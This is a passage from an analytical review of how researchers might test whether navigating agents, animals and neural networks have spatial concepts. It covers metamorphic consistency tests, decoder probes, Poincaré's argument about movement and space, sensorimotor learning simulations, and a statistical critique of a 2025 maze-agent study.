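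Reversing a journey is easier for an agent that stores a vector than for one that has memorised a list of turns. The first only has to reverse the vector, while the second must run through the list backwards and swap left with right. Desert ants reverse their vector so rigidly that it limits them. Voegeli and colleagues describe experiments in which ants repeatedly had to walk home from a spot near the food rather than from the food itself. The ants adjusted their homeward course somewhat, but their outward course shifted by the same amount, as if they could not store the two separately. A very inflexible system can therefore succeed at reversal.

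Testing an agent from a new viewpoint can rule out that it only matches its present view with a stored one, but not that it recognises landmarks. Warren describes people who tried to walk to a remembered spot in a virtual landscape. On bare ground they missed it by 47 per cent of the straight-line distance. Among coloured poles they missed it by only 11 per cent, even though they approached from a direction that differed by 53° on average from the one they had learned. They seem to have set off in roughly the right direction and then used the poles to correct their course. When the experimenters secretly shifted a cluster of poles that surrounded the target, people walked to the poles' new position.

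Changing an agent's body or sensors can help show which strategy it uses, because different strategies should go wrong in different ways. If a trainer halves the length of the agent's step, a memorised "four steps north" will take it 2 m instead of 4 m, while an agent that checks its movement against the passing scene could notice the difference. In a real case, the ants' narrow view of the sky distorted their compass by an amount that depended on the time of day. Ants that should have underestimated the distance between the feeders searched too close, and ants that should have overestimated it searched too far away. An error of the predicted size is better evidence about the ants' method than a correct answer would have been, because several methods give the correct answer.

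A tester can also move the goal, let the agent find it once from one starting point, and then test the agent from the others. If the agent learned a separate route from each starting point, it has to relearn every route, whereas an agent with a single record of the goal's position can revise all its routes at once. Revising routes quickly is not enough to show that an agent has a spatial concept, though, because Shani and Dayan's agent can do this too.

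All these tests are also harder to interpret for trained networks, because a network that has practised on thousands of mazes with blocked paths, moving goals or varying step lengths may have learned responses to those changes. The test has to differ from the training, so experimenters need to know what the training contained.

### Checking an agent's answers against each other

A robot can also navigate successfully while misjudging the space around it. *MetaSpace* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that takes a 2 m doorway to be 1.8 m high but still gets through because the robot is 1.7 m tall. The paper's alternative is metamorphic testing, a software engineering method for cases where nobody knows the correct output. For example, a tester may not know the sine of some number *x*, but a program that gives different values for sin(*x*) and sin(π − *x*) must contain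 a mistake.

Xu and colleagues wrote six such relations for space:

- Directions must combine, so that east followed by north gives north-east.
- Swapping two things must reverse the direction between them and leave the distance unchanged.
- Nothing can lie in two directions, or at two distances, at once.
- Distances must obey the triangle inequality, by which no side of a triangle is longer than the other two together.
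- An object's apparent size must shrink in proportion as its distance grows.
- The ratio between two objects' real sizes must stay the same from one view to the next.

Suppose the agent on the cleared ground reports that it is 8 m from the first corner and 4 m from the second, and that the two corners are 3 m apart. A tester who has never seen the place can tell that at least one of these distances must be wrong, because 8 is more than 4 + 3.

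The 30,300 test cases came from 158 recorded runs by simulated household robots, robot arms and drones. Xu and colleagues tested six agents on them, each driven by a model that takes in both images and text. An agent's score is the share of cases without a violation. The six agents averaged between 0.44 and 0.52, while five people who answered a tenth of the cases averaged 0.96. The agents did worst on direction, where they scored below 0.38. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so these scores are a poor guide to how newer models would do.

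In a follow-up, GPT-4o scored 0.11 on questions about direction that required a change of viewpoint. Asking it to reason step by step raised the score to 0.15, while asking it to first place the objects on an eleven-by-eleven grid raised it to 0.45. The model could evidently extract much of the layout from the images, but it did not organise that information unless told to.

Consistency comes close to what inferentialists require, since an agent that passes a consistency test has to respect what follows from "it is on the left". But consistent answers can still be false. An agent that swapped left and right throughout would satisfy every directional relation. Xu and colleagues pooled the errors that their method, MetaSpace, and five others had found on the same runs, and reviewers judged 1,080 of them to matter for the task. MetaSpace had missed 92 of these, in which the answers were false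 but agreed with each other. A model might also have learned from text that west is the opposite of east, and apply that rule to its own answers without understanding the scene any better. Journeys test whether the agent has the layout right, because an agent that acts on a mirror image of it ends up in the wrong place.

### Looking inside the agent

With an artificial agent, the tester can also examine the network directly. The usual tool is a decoder, a second model trained to predict some quantity from the network's internal activity. Researchers record the hidden state *h* and the agent's true position at many moments, then fit *W* and *b* in a formula such as position ≈ *Wh* + *b*. They test the formula on journeys they left out of the fitting. If it works, the hidden state carries information about position.

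A powerful decoder may read an agent's position from its hidden state by memorising which state goes with which square. Researchers can check for this with a control task, in which they give every square an arbitrary label, such as a random number from one to ten, and train the same kind of decoder to read the labels. The agent had no reason to represent these labels, so if the decoder reads them almost as well as it reads position, its success comes mostly from memorising. Researchers can also repeat the decoding on an untrained network, because even random connections preserve some trace of recent input.

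Even with these controls, a decoder can compute a position that the agent itself never computed. Suppose the hidden state after the three-leg walk contains only a list of moves: 4 m north, 3 m east, 4 m south. A simple decoder can add up the moves and give the agent's position as 3 m east of home. Networks can easily contain information that they do not use, especially when their input includes their own past moves.

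Rats, too, can have an accurate internal signal of which way they are facing and still fail almost completely at a spatial task. Some of their brain cells fire only when the head points in a particular direction, so a researcher can read the animal's heading from them. Duvelle and Grieves describe the one study that recorded such cells in Tolman's kind of maze. Between training and test, the cells' preferred directions shifted by less than 1° on average, yet the rats made an average of 5.5 wrong choices and chose the shortcut first in only one of 16 tests. The rats may still have used the signal, since they could know which way they were facing without knowing where the food was.

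To find out whether an agent uses a representation, researchers have to intervene on it. They might alter the hidden state just enough that the decoder places the agent 4 m east of home instead of its actual 3 m. If the agent relies on that representation, it should now walk 4 m west to get home. If it heads for the first corner instead, it should set off 45° west of north, rather than the correct 37° or so, and walk about 5.7 m. If only the trip home changes, the network probably has something like a running vector. If both trips change as predicted, one representation serves both, which comes closer to meeting the generality constraint. Transplanting one blind agent's memory into another is a similar intervention.

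The change can also push the network into a state that it would never reach on its own, and odd behaviour would then mean little. Researchers therefore compare it with a random change of the same size. They also need to test a behaviour that the rival explanations predict differently. Duvelle and Grieves discuss an experiment on rats with damage to the hippocampus, a brain region important for spatial memory. The rats scattered their choices if the damage came before training but still preferred the shortcut if it came afterwards. This could mean that the hippocampus builds the map and other regions use it, but the rats may instead have chosen the shortcut because it lay right beside the trained path, where rats tend to go anyway.

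### Can a test that people fail be fair?

People are the only navigators that everyone agrees have spatial concepts, so their performance is an important comparison. In *Wormholes in virtual space*, Warren and colleagues (2017) built a virtual maze that could not exist physically. Two "wormholes" moved the walker to another part of the maze and turned the surroundings by 90° without any visible break. People learned this maze as quickly as an ordinary one, and only one in fifty noticed anything odd, according to *Metric information in cognitive maps*.

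When the walls vanished and participants had to walk straight to a remembered object, those who had learned the ordinary maze were off by 4.4° on average. Those who had learned the impossible maze with the wormhole were off by 37.4°, towards where the wormhole had led them. They placed the same object at two spots 6 m apart, depending on where they started. A metric map gives each object a single location, so Warren concludes that people instead have labelled graphs, whose local measurements have not been made consistent with one another.

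*Metric information in cognitive maps* uses the same data to argue instead for a metric map, in which the impossible maze is bent to fit ordinary space. A later experiment by Warren and others is harder to explain that way. People learned the locations of seven objects around a loop that did not quite close, and then turned to face them from memory. Their errors drifted to the left when the experimenters asked about the objects clockwise, and to the right when they asked anticlockwise. A single map, however distorted, should give one direction for each pair of objects. The evidence favours a labelled graph but does not settle the matter, because asking in order may have encouraged people to work their way around the loop. *Route selection in non-Euclidean virtual environments* also notes that an accurate enough labelled graph would be indistinguishable from a map when people point at things.

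*Spatial memory distortions for the shapes of walked paths* cites several studies in which people's remembered layouts violate symmetry or the triangle inequality. MetaSpace checks some of the same relations. The five people who scored 0.96 were looking at pictures and could take as long as they liked. They would probably have scored lower if they had been recalling a walk, so a comparison between people and agents is fair only if both have the same chance to look.

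The wormhole maze does not show that its visitors lack the concept of distance. If concepts are separate from navigational memory, as Shea holds, a visitor's memory of the maze can be inconsistent while their concept of distance is sound. Metric consistency is therefore not necessary for having spatial concepts, though it is still a good way to tell a map from a graph. It would not be sufficient either, because Shani and Dayan's agent could achieve it using its built-in coordinates. A better test might be to tell the navigator that it has contradicted itself. A person who hears that they have put one object in two places can work out that they were misled on at least one of their walks, and can start to wonder about the maze.

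## Why might an agent have to act to acquire an idea of space?

An agent that passes every test of spatial knowledge could have acquired that knowledge in several ways. In a classic argument, the French mathematician Henri Poincaré held that a being that had never moved could not acquire the idea of space, however good its senses were. Several robotics researchers have since tried to turn his argument into working simulations.

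### Poincaré's argument

In *On the Foundations of Geometry* (1898), Poincaré imagines a man with a single eye that cannot move. Light falls on four points of his retina, A, B, C and D. We would say that A is as far from B as C is from D if one small eye movement would carry the image at A to C and the image at B to D. Because the man cannot make that movement, Poincaré thinks that asking whether the two distances are equal would be as meaningless to him as asking whether smells differ from sights more than sounds differ from touches.

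Muscle sensations alone do not give an agent the spatial arrangement it lacks. Tightening the biceps feels the same whichever way the arm is pointing, though it moves the hand in different directions. In *Science and Hypothesis*, Poincaré observes that if every muscle's sensation counted separately, the space of our movements would have as many dimensions as we have muscles.

Poincaré looks at how sensations change. If a ball that is blue on one side and red on the other turns round in front of you, you see blue change to red. You see the same change if a blue liquid in a jar turns red through a chemical reaction. You can see blue again by walking round the ball, but no movement of yours will make the liquid look blue again. A sensory change is compensable if an agent can cancel it by moving. Poincaré calls compensable changes displacements and the others alterations.

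A second ball, green and yellow, shares no colours with the first. If it makes the same half turn, the same walk cancels the change, and for Poincaré this is the only reason to call the two changes the same displacement. You recognise the walk as the same by how it feels in your muscles, so you don't need any geometry beforehand.

Displacements also combine, so that one followed by another makes a third, and you can undo each of them. Mathematicians call a set of operations that behaves like this a group, and Poincaré derives the main properties of space from the way displacements combine. For example, displacements always combine into further displacements only if every spot allows the same movements, which is what it means for space to be the same everywhere. Euclid's geometry also requires that shifts without turning form a group of their own, in which order makes no difference. Three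 steps east and then two north lead to the same place as two north and then three east. Lobachevsky's geometry, in which parallel lines behave differently, has no such group.

An agent could also use compensable changes to count the independent ways of moving that it shares with its surroundings. Laflaquière, Argentieri and colleagues (2012), in *A Non-linear Approach to Space Dimension Perception by a Naive Agent*, simulated a head that could turn in three ways, with two eyes that could each turn in three more. Three lights around it could each move in two directions over a sphere. The agent could vary its sensations in 9 independent ways by moving alone, and the lights could vary them in 6. When everything moved, the sensations varied in 12 independent ways instead of 15, so 3 must be common to both. These are the three turns of the head, which can cancel a rotation of all the lights together.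 The agent needs only its sensations to find these numbers, although the simplest method became less reliable as movements grew larger than about a millionth of a degree.

A being that could not move could not restore its earlier sensations after an object moved, so it would have no reason to distinguish displacements (changes in position) from alterations (changes in state). Poincaré adds that movement would not help if it were involuntary or if the being could not feel itself moving.

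He thinks movement is necessary but not sufficient. Cancellation is never exact, because real objects bend and expand. In his view, we treat a change that we can almost cancel as an exact displacement plus a small alteration. We can do so because the mind already contains models of several possible groups, and experience only helps us find the one that fits best. An agent built to follow his account would therefore need some capacity for finding this kind of structure in its sensations, as well as the ability to move.

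Poincaré probably overstates how little the motionless man could know when he says that the man could not even tell which points of his retina are close together. Neighbouring points usually receive similar light, so a record of these similarities would give a rough map of the retina. He might even infer from it that A is as far from B as C is from D. But he still could not cancel the turning of the ball, so the argument about displacements and alterations holds.

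### A sensor with five positions

A small example shows what an agent could learn from displacements. A sensor inside the agent's body can sit at any of five positions and measures the brightness of whatever is in front of it. The agent scans a scene, the scene shifts by one position, and the agent scans again. It later repeats this with a different scene.

| Position | First scene, before | First scene, after | Second scene, before | Second scene, after |
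|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 7 | 9 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| 3 | 1 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 0 |

The agent pairs each old position with the new position that gives the same reading. In the first scene, the 8 was at position 2 and is now at position 3. The whole pairing is 1→2, 2→3, 3→4, 4→5, and position 5 has no partner because what was there has moved out of range. The second scene contains different brightnesses but gives the same pairing. The agent can also use the pairing to work out how to cancel the change. For example, a sensor that was at position 2 should move to position 3.

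With an alteration, the matches depend on the scene. If every light in the first scene doubles in brightness, the readings become 6, 16, 2, 12 and 8, and the matches are 2→5 and 4→1. Doubling the brightness in the second scene gives 18, 4, 10, 0 and 14, and the only match is 4→4.

The agent does not have to know that the positions are evenly spaced. It might have only a muscle reading for each of the five positions, such as 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16. A shift by one place pairs the reading 0 with 1, and 9 with 16. The readings differ by 1 in the first pair and by 7 in the second, but the same displacement links both pairs, so the agent can treat the positions in each pair as the same distance apart. It can also apply the pairing twice, which links position 1 to 3, 2 to 4, and 3 to 5. This gives the pairing for a shift of two places, which the agent may never have encountered.

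### Telling a shift from a deformation

Terekhov and O'Regan (2016), in *Space as an Invention of Active Agents*, turn this pairing into a general method. Let *p* be the agent's body reading, its internal signal of where its sensor is, and let *s*(*p*) be the sensory input it gets there. After a displacement, the input at a body reading *p*′ is *s*′(*p*′). A function φ links the old and new body readings that give the same input:

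φ(*p*) = *p*′ whenever *s*(*p*) = *s*′(*p*′)

For any one displacement, φ is the same whatever the scene contains.

*Learning abstract perceptual notions* (Terekhov and O'Regan, 2014) had already applied the method to a sensor sliding along a line, whose body readings were a very distorted guide to its position. The agent used 191 displacements to work out a new measure of distance, which assigned the same distance to any two pairs of readings linked by the same function. The rescaled readings closely matched the sensor's true positions, much as the agent in the example could respace 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16 evenly.

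The agent in the 2016 paper is two-dimensional. It has a square retina with nine light sensors, which slides in a tray. Eight unevenly spaced body sensors detect the retina's position. The agent scans a field of 200 lights, jumps to a new place, scans again and matches the two records. It collects 8,281 functions by repeating this for many different jumps.

Terekhov and O'Regan showed the agent a ring of lights that moved, then another shape, such as a square or a star, that moved by a similar amount. Although the two shapes produced quite different input, the agent compared the functions for the two movements to judge whether they were the same displacement.

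In the next test, the agent jumped while the ring stretched or shrank by up to 50 per cent along one axis. The body sensors distort the scene so much that a shift can look like a deformation and a deformation like a slight shift. The agent searched its functions for the one that best predicted the new input from the old. If even the best function left a large error, no displacement could account for the change, and the agent concluded that the ring had changed shape. This is Poincaré's distinction between displacement and alteration, except that the agent tries out possible cancellations in its records without having to perform them.

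The agent could also apply the functions one after another to tell when a path of two, three or four jumps had brought it to the same relative position as a single jump would. Matthen's creature, which uses its routes out of A to work out the way from B to C, would need to be able to do this and to run a function backwards.

Unlike the left unit in the maze agent, these functions apply equally to a ring and a star, so the agent represents a displacement separately from the thing displaced. Newen and Bartels ask for this kind of separation, and the generality constraint requires it too. But the agent can only compare displacements, combine them and check whether one fits, which is far from using them in many different thoughts.

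The agent's designers also programmed it to match body readings, so it did not discover for itself that matching them is worthwhile. It learned only from rigid displacements, though this may matter less than it seems. In a pilot run, scenes that stretched as well as shifted gave functions with less than 3 per cent as many matching points as rigid displacements did. These functions also varied from scene to scene, so a simple rule could have discarded them.

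What the agent treats as spatial depends on how it can move. Its retina slides but does not turn, so it treats position as spatial and orientation as a non-spatial property, like colour. Terekhov and O'Regan say that an agent able to stretch its retina and body could come to treat stretching as a displacement, and that even an agent in a world of sounds could build a similar structure from pitch. This fits Poincaré's view that our idea of space reflects our movements. It also means that an agent can follow his method correctly and still acquire an idea of space that differs from ours.

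### Learning space by predicting images

Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz (2019), in *Unsupervised Emergence of Egocentric Spatial Structure from Sensorimotor Prediction*, asked whether a neural network would find this structure without being told to look for it. They simulated a jointed arm with a camera at its tip, in a room full of objects. The network received the current image and the arm's current and next motor states (the settings of its joints), and had to predict the next image. The first part of the network turned each motor state into three numbers. The second part predicted the next image from these numbers and the current image. Training reduced only the error in the predicted image, so it did not directly reward the network for arranging the numbers like positions in space. The network never received the camera's true position.

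Two regularities could help it to predict. The first is topological, which means that it concerns which positions are close to which. Write *p*₁ and *p*₂ for two camera positions, and *s*₁ and *s*₂ for the images from them. While the room stays still, and provided that different positions give different images,

|*s*₁ − *s*₂| is tiny if and only if |*p*₁ − *p*₂| is tiny.

Different joint settings that put the camera in the same place always give the same image, so the network can represent them in the same way instead of learning each one separately.

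The second regularity is metric, and concerns distances. Let the room shift by δ, and let the arm find two new motor states that give the same two images as before. The camera must have shifted with the room both times, so its new positions are *p*₁′ = *p*₁ + δ and *p*₂′ = *p*₂ + δ. Subtracting one from the other removes the shift:

*p*₂′ − *p*₁′ = *p*₂ − *p*₁

The joints moved differently on the two occasions but moved the camera the same distance in the same direction. Similarly, in the five-position example, the positions with muscle readings of 0 and 1 are as far apart as those with readings of 9 and 16.

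Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz compared three kinds of exploration:

- The room moved between the two images of every pair, so the first image was little use for predicting the second.
- The room never moved, which made the topological regularity available but not the metric one.
- The room stayed still during each pair and moved afterwards, which made both available.

Each version ran 50 times with the arm and 50 times in a simpler grid world. The topological measure is high when the network gives very different numbers to camera positions that are close together. The metric measure is the average error in the distances between points that remains after stretching, turning and shifting the network's arrangement to fit the true positions as well as possible. It is expressed as a fraction of the largest true distance.

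In the grid world, the topological and metric dissimilarities were both high when the room moved within pairs. The topological dissimilarity was low in the other two cases, while the metric dissimilarity was intermediate when the room never moved and very low when it moved between pairs. *Unsupervised Emergence of Spatial Structure from Sensorimotor Prediction* (Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz, 2018) gives figures for an earlier version with ten runs, in which the arm carried distance sensors and the surroundings moved after every hundred pairs.

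| Exploration | Average distance error, grid world | Average distance error, arm |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings move within each pair | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Surroundings never move | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Surroundings move between pairs | 0.002 | 0.014 |

When the surroundings moved between pairs, the network's three numbers were almost as good as two coordinates for the sensor's position. These coordinates are egocentric, because they give the sensor's position relative to the base of the arm. They do not give the location of anything in the room, and Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz leave allocentric representation to later work.

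With the arm, the network learned a rough layout even when the room moved within every pair. Because the room had walls, its far left was never in view when the arm was stretched out to the right, and each posture had its own typical range of images. The network could use these statistics to infer roughly which postures were close together. The motionless man might learn which points of his retina are neighbours in a similar way.

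A room that slides around an arm is an unusual setting for learning. In *Emergence of Spatial Coordinates via Exploration*, Laflaquière (2020) instead had the agent jump around in ten rooms. Moving the agent rather than the room makes no difference to what a camera sees. The agent also had an extra motor signal that had no effect. The three kinds of exploration ranked in the same order over 30 runs.

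It is still unclear why the network arranges its numbers so neatly. According to the 2018 paper, its second part should in theory be able to predict just as well from a jumbled arrangement, as long as no information is missing. The likely reason is that a regular arrangement is easier to learn from, since the network can apply what it learns about one movement to all the equivalent ones.

### Movement without choice

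The experimenters chose every movement for these networks by picking motor states at random. They stored the results and trained each network on random samples of them. The network's perceptions never influenced the arm's next movement, so this was only half of perception-action coupling. A second network without an arm could learn just as much from the same stored data.

The results therefore suggest that the learner needs a signal indicating how its sensor has moved, and surroundings that stay still long enough for each movement to have a consistent effect. To learn distances, the network also needed the surroundings to shift between movements. The experiments provide no evidence that the learner must control its own movement. Random movement was enough here because the network always received accurate information about it, although Poincaré's account required voluntary movement.

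The 2018 paper goes further and concludes that action is essential. It says that an agent with only sensory input could not have achieved these results, and doubts that purely passive learning can yield spatial knowledge. This network did need motor signals, because it computes its representation from them. But the experiments did not test a learner that received consistent images without motor signals, such as a film shot by someone walking through a house where nothing else moves. The version that the paper likens to passive learning kept the motor signals and made successive images inconsistent. Experiments that separate control of movement from its sensory effects, such as one on kittens that Terekhov and O'Regan cite, are more relevant to whether the learner itself has to act.

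Choosing its own movements could still help an agent learn faster. *Discovering space* (Laflaquière, O'Regan and colleagues, 2018) suggests that an agent might try to cancel changes because knowing which ones it can undo gives it more control over its experience. Such an agent could choose the movements that would teach it most, while an agent that moves at random would waste many of its attempts. That seems plausible, but the agent could eventually have learned the same things without choosing its movements.

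### From movement to concepts

Much of this work draws on O'Regan and Noë's wider theory of perception. Laflaquière and colleagues summarise it as the view that perceiving depends on mastering sensorimotor contingencies, the regular ways in which an agent's actions change its sensory input. Terekhov and O'Regan give the example of a touch on the arm. Feeling it consists in knowing, among other things, that the sensation will stop if you move your arm away and that you will see something there if you look. The simulations support only a causal claim, not this claim about what perception consists in.

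In *The Embodied Mind*, a chapter of *Philosophy in the Flesh* (1999), Lakoff and Johnson define an embodied concept as a neural structure that is part of the brain's system for perceiving and moving, or uses that system. This claim is stronger than saying that thinking happens in a brain, which they call trivial. Because we reason with concepts, on their view the system we use to perceive and move also does much of our reasoning.

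Lakoff and Johnson describe image schemas, simple patterns that recur in bodily experience. The container schema, for example, has an inside, an outside and a boundary. If a coin is in a purse and the purse is in a bag, then the coin is in the bag, and anyone who has packed a bag can see this without learning a rule of logic. They say we often think of categories as containers too, which would explain why it seems natural to say that dogs fall "within" the category of animals.

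In *On the Birth and Growth of Concepts*, the developmental psychologist Jean Mandler (2008) gives image schemas a role in infancy. She argues that infants build their first concepts from a small innate stock of spatial primitives, such as "thing", "motion" and "container". When a baby watches someone put an apple in a bowl, a mechanism that depends on attention reduces the scene to something like "thing into container". An infant's first concept of an animal is just a thing that starts moving by itself and interacts with other things, sometimes from a distance.

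Mandler's evidence comes partly from imitation studies. An experimenter gives a toy dog a drink from a cup, then hands the infant the cup with a different toy dog and another toy animal, such as a rabbit. An infant who chooses between the two at random has probably understood the first dog only as an animal. Mandler concludes from such studies that infants of 7 to 11 months have broad concepts such as "animal" and "container" but not yet "dog" or "cup", although they can already see the difference between dogs and cats.

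Mandler uses "concept" for knowledge that could become available to conscious thought, which is a narrower sense than the one used here. If she is right, spatial concepts are among the first we have, and many others depend on them. But her account gives little support to the claim that infants have to act to acquire spatial concepts. In her account, infants mostly watch other things move, and innate primitives provide some of what Poincaré thought came from voluntary movement.

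The neuropsychologists Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza object to claims, like Lakoff and Johnson's, that the brain's control of movement is part of what makes up a concept. Brain areas that control movement often become active when people read a word such as "kick", but this activity may accompany the concept without being part of it. Similarly, a dog that has learned to expect food when a bell rings will salivate at the sound, but salivating is not part of hearing the bell. Mahon and Caramazza also point to patients with brain damage who can no longer use certain tools properly but can still name them and say what they are for. If the skill were an essential part of the concept, these patients should have lost the concept too.

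Lakoff and Johnson could reply that a concept may draw on many parts of the sensorimotor system, and the patients have lost only some of those parts. They could also say that "left" is more closely tied to movement than "hammer". The first reply makes their view hard to test unless they specify which losses would damage which concepts. But the objection does not affect Poincaré's argument, because he was explaining how we acquire the idea of space, and the patients had been moving about and handling tools for years before their injuries.

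## Did the maze agents of a 2025 study come to understand direction and distance?

Jin and Jia, of Tsinghua University, trained an agent to cross ten-by-ten mazes and concluded that it internalises direction, distance and the layout of obstacles. They describe repeated perception-action coupling as "crucial" for this kind of understanding.

They posted the paper in April 2025 and revised it once, twelve days later. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same maze task and adds several arcade-style games. Both papers have the same first author, listed as Li Jin on one and Jin Li on the other. The later paper contains the best replies to several objections to the earlier one.

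### How the agents learned

Each square of a maze, apart from the start and the goal, had about a 30 per cent chance of containing an obstacle. The program discarded any layout in which obstacles cut off part of the open ground. The agent saw a three-by-three block of squares centred on its own and could move up, down, left or right. Its network was a gated recurrent unit, a recurrent network that learns how much of its old memory to keep at each step, with a hidden state of 128 numbers. When the agent reached the goal, the program returned it to the start without resetting the hidden state, so the agent could use what it had found out on its first attempt.

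The training imitated evolution. In each generation, the program created up to 100,000 slightly altered copies of one network and tested them all in the same 200 new mazes. It ranked the copies by the length of their last successful path, then shifted the parent network's connection strengths towards those of the best copies. After about 8,000 generations, the agents regularly found near-optimal routes. Jin and Jia report high success rates but give no figures.

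This training complicates the idea that an agent learns about space by moving through it. An agent's connection strengths never change during its lifetime, so any grasp of direction it has must be present when it enters its first maze. Wandering teaches it only the layout of that maze. Jin and Jia could reply that earlier copies of the agent acted in mazes, and that their successes and failures shaped the network. That is a fair reply, and on Millikan's theory selection can give a representation its content just as learning can. But a grasp of direction acquired this way would be more like an instinct than like the concepts that Lakoff and Johnson trace to a creature's own bodily experience.

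Jin and Jia also argue that the agents cannot have memorised their mazes, because a ten-by-ten grid allows 2¹⁰⁰ arrangements of obstacles. But a stimulus-response mapping only has to cover what the agent can see, which is eight squares besides its own. Ignoring the goal, there are at most 2⁸ = 256 different views, and training could easily fix a response to each.

Those responses alone would not make an agent efficient, since many places look alike. Jin and Jia report that random networks and networks without gated memory rarely shortened their paths as much after first finding the goal, so memory matters. But the agent always starts from the same square, so a running vector from the start to the goal, combined with a rule for getting around obstacles, might account for most of the short routes without a map.

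### Loops in the agent's memory

Once an agent has settled on a route, it walks from start to goal, returns to the start, and walks the same route again. Jin and Jia found that its hidden state repeats as well. If *q* is the agent's position and *h* its hidden state, then after some number of steps *T* both are back almost exactly where they were:

(*q*ₜ₊ₜ′, *h*ₜ₊ₜ′) ≈ (*q*ₜ, *h*ₜ), where *t*′ = *T*

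The loop is called a limit cycle if nearby states also drift back onto it. To test for one, researchers nudge the hidden state and track the gap δ between the nudged run and the original. The Lyapunov exponent is the average of log(δₜ₊₁/δₜ), so a negative value means the gap shrinks.

In their text, Jin and Jia give −0.1 to −0.4 as typical values of this exponent for stable loops, but their histogram for the trained network peaks at about −0.004. If both are rates per step, a disturbance halves in 7 steps at −0.1 and in about 173 steps at −0.004. A long averaging period could explain the difference, because the average would include steps after the disturbance has almost vanished. Li and colleagues average over 1,000 steps. Both figures are negative, while the exponent for a random network peaks at about +0.028, so training does seem to have made the loops stable.

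Jin and Jia take a stable loop as a sign that the agent has deeply internalised its strategy, but very simple systems also have stable loops. For example, suppose a network has a single unit that halves its old value and adds its input, and the input is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. If the unit starts at 0, its values are 1, 0.5, 1.25, 0.625, 1.31, 0.66, and they end up alternating between 1.33 and 0.67. If it starts at 10, its values are 6, 3, 2.5, 1.25, 1.63, 0.81, and they end up alternating between the same two numbers. This alternation is a limit cycle, even though the unit has nothing to do with space. Li and colleagues prove more generally that a repeating input drives a network into a single loop if the network's own dynamics shrink differences between states.

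Li and colleagues answer the objection that the loops are therefore trivial. They record what an agent sees along a settled route and play the recording repeatedly to the network, starting from 100,000 random hidden states. Then they keep only the loops in which the network's outputs match the moves that produced the recording. Most of the stable loops fail this test, and Li and colleagues call the ones that fail "ghost orbits". The loops that pass would sustain themselves in a real maze.

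The test excludes anything like the one-unit network, which makes no moves, but it would not exclude an agent that had memorised "up, up, right", because that agent would also make the correct moves and so see the correct views. Li and colleagues found similar loops in arcade games and in other types of network. Recovery from a nudge was much slower in two games, *Bossfight* and *Bigfish*, where the player mostly reacts to moving enemies or fish. This suggests that the loops come from repeating the same task, whether or not the task requires any knowledge of space.

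### Turning a path into a picture

To relate hidden states to space, Jin and Jia needed to compare routes of different lengths and shapes. They turned each route into a grey picture of 21 by 21 pixels, or 441 numbers. A pixel is brightest on the path and gets darker with its distance *d* from the nearest point of the path:

brightness = max(0, α − β*d*)

With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, a pixel two units from the path has a brightness of 0.5, and a pixel four or more units away is black. The difference between two routes is the straight-line distance between their lists of 441 numbers. When Li and colleagues tried this measure on made-up paths, a neighbouring path had a distance of 4.38 and a remote one 7.35, the order a person would give them.

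The pictures show only where the agent went and contain no obstacles. A match between hidden states and pictures is therefore at best indirect evidence that the agent represents the layout of the maze, although Jin and Jia list the layout among the things it has learned.

The pictures also don't show the order in which the agent visited the squares. An upward path and a downward path over the same squares would look identical unless the pictures had a common starting point. Jin and Jia report that the pictures separate by direction, forming a ring that runs from "up" through "right" to "down". Jin and Jia therefore presumably drew every path from the same point. If so, each picture shows the shape of a route relative to its start, and the same route in two different corners of a maze would give the same picture.

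Jin and Jia found a similar ring when they reduced the hidden states to two or three dimensions. They sensibly don't base their conclusion on it, because a two-dimensional view of 128 numbers leaves out most of the dimensions.

### Canonical correlation

They relied instead on canonical correlation analysis, a method for finding what two sets of measurements have in common (Bykhovskaya and Gorin, 2024, *Canonical Correlation Analysis*). Here one set is the hidden states, with 128 numbers for each sample, and the other is the path pictures, with 441. The method finds a weighted sum of the 128 numbers and a weighted sum of the 441 that rise and fall together as closely as possible across the samples. The correlation between these two sums is the first canonical correlation. The method then finds the best pair of sums uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on.

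Suppose a hidden state has only two units. One holds the number of steps east plus the number north, and the other holds the number east minus the number north. Neither unit alone is enough to tell how far east a path goes. For example, the first unit is 4 for a path of three steps east and one north, and also for a path of one step east and three north. But half the sum of the two units is the number of steps east, and half their difference is the number of steps north. If both numbers can also be recovered from the pictures, the first two canonical correlations are both 1.

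Jin and Jia found correlations of 0.8 to 0.9 or more in the first five to ten pairs. They conclude that the network has captured both the general direction and the fine details of its paths.

A network that had memorised its route as a list of moves could also score highly. Its hidden state might have one unit for each step, which holds 1 if the step goes right, −1 if it goes left and 0 otherwise. The sum of these units is how far to the right of its start the path ends, which the picture also shows. Similar units for up and down would give the vertical part. Because the pictures show routes, one would expect a stored route to match them, and the method does not show whether the network ever computes the sums.

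### How strongly would pure noise correlate?

The method adjusts 128 + 441 = 569 weights, so it can fit coincidences in the data. With fewer than 569 samples, it could find a perfect correlation between two sets of random numbers. More samples reduce the problem but do not remove it. *High-dimensional canonical correlation analysis* (Bykhovskaya and Gorin, 2023) describes a result that Kenneth Wachter published in 1980. When the number of samples is not much larger than the number of measurements, most of the canonical correlations between two independent data sets are well above zero.

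For *N* independent samples of pure noise, the largest correlation is close to

√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √(*b*(1 − *a*)), where *a* = 128/*N* and *b* = 441/*N*

and the smallest is close to the difference between the same two square roots. With 1,000 samples, *a* is 0.128 and *b* is 0.441. The square roots are then 0.27 and 0.62, which add up to 0.89.

| Independent samples | Smallest correlation in pure noise | Largest correlation in pure noise |
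|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.89 |
| 4,000 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 5,000 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.32 |

With 1,000 samples, Jin and Jia's main correlations would have meant very little. They give 4,000 as an example of their sample size, and with that many samples, noise alone produces a correlation of only about 0.5. Measured correlations are also too high when there is a real relationship, but only slightly if the relationship is strong. With 4,000 independent samples, a measured correlation of 0.8 corresponds to a true one of about 0.76.

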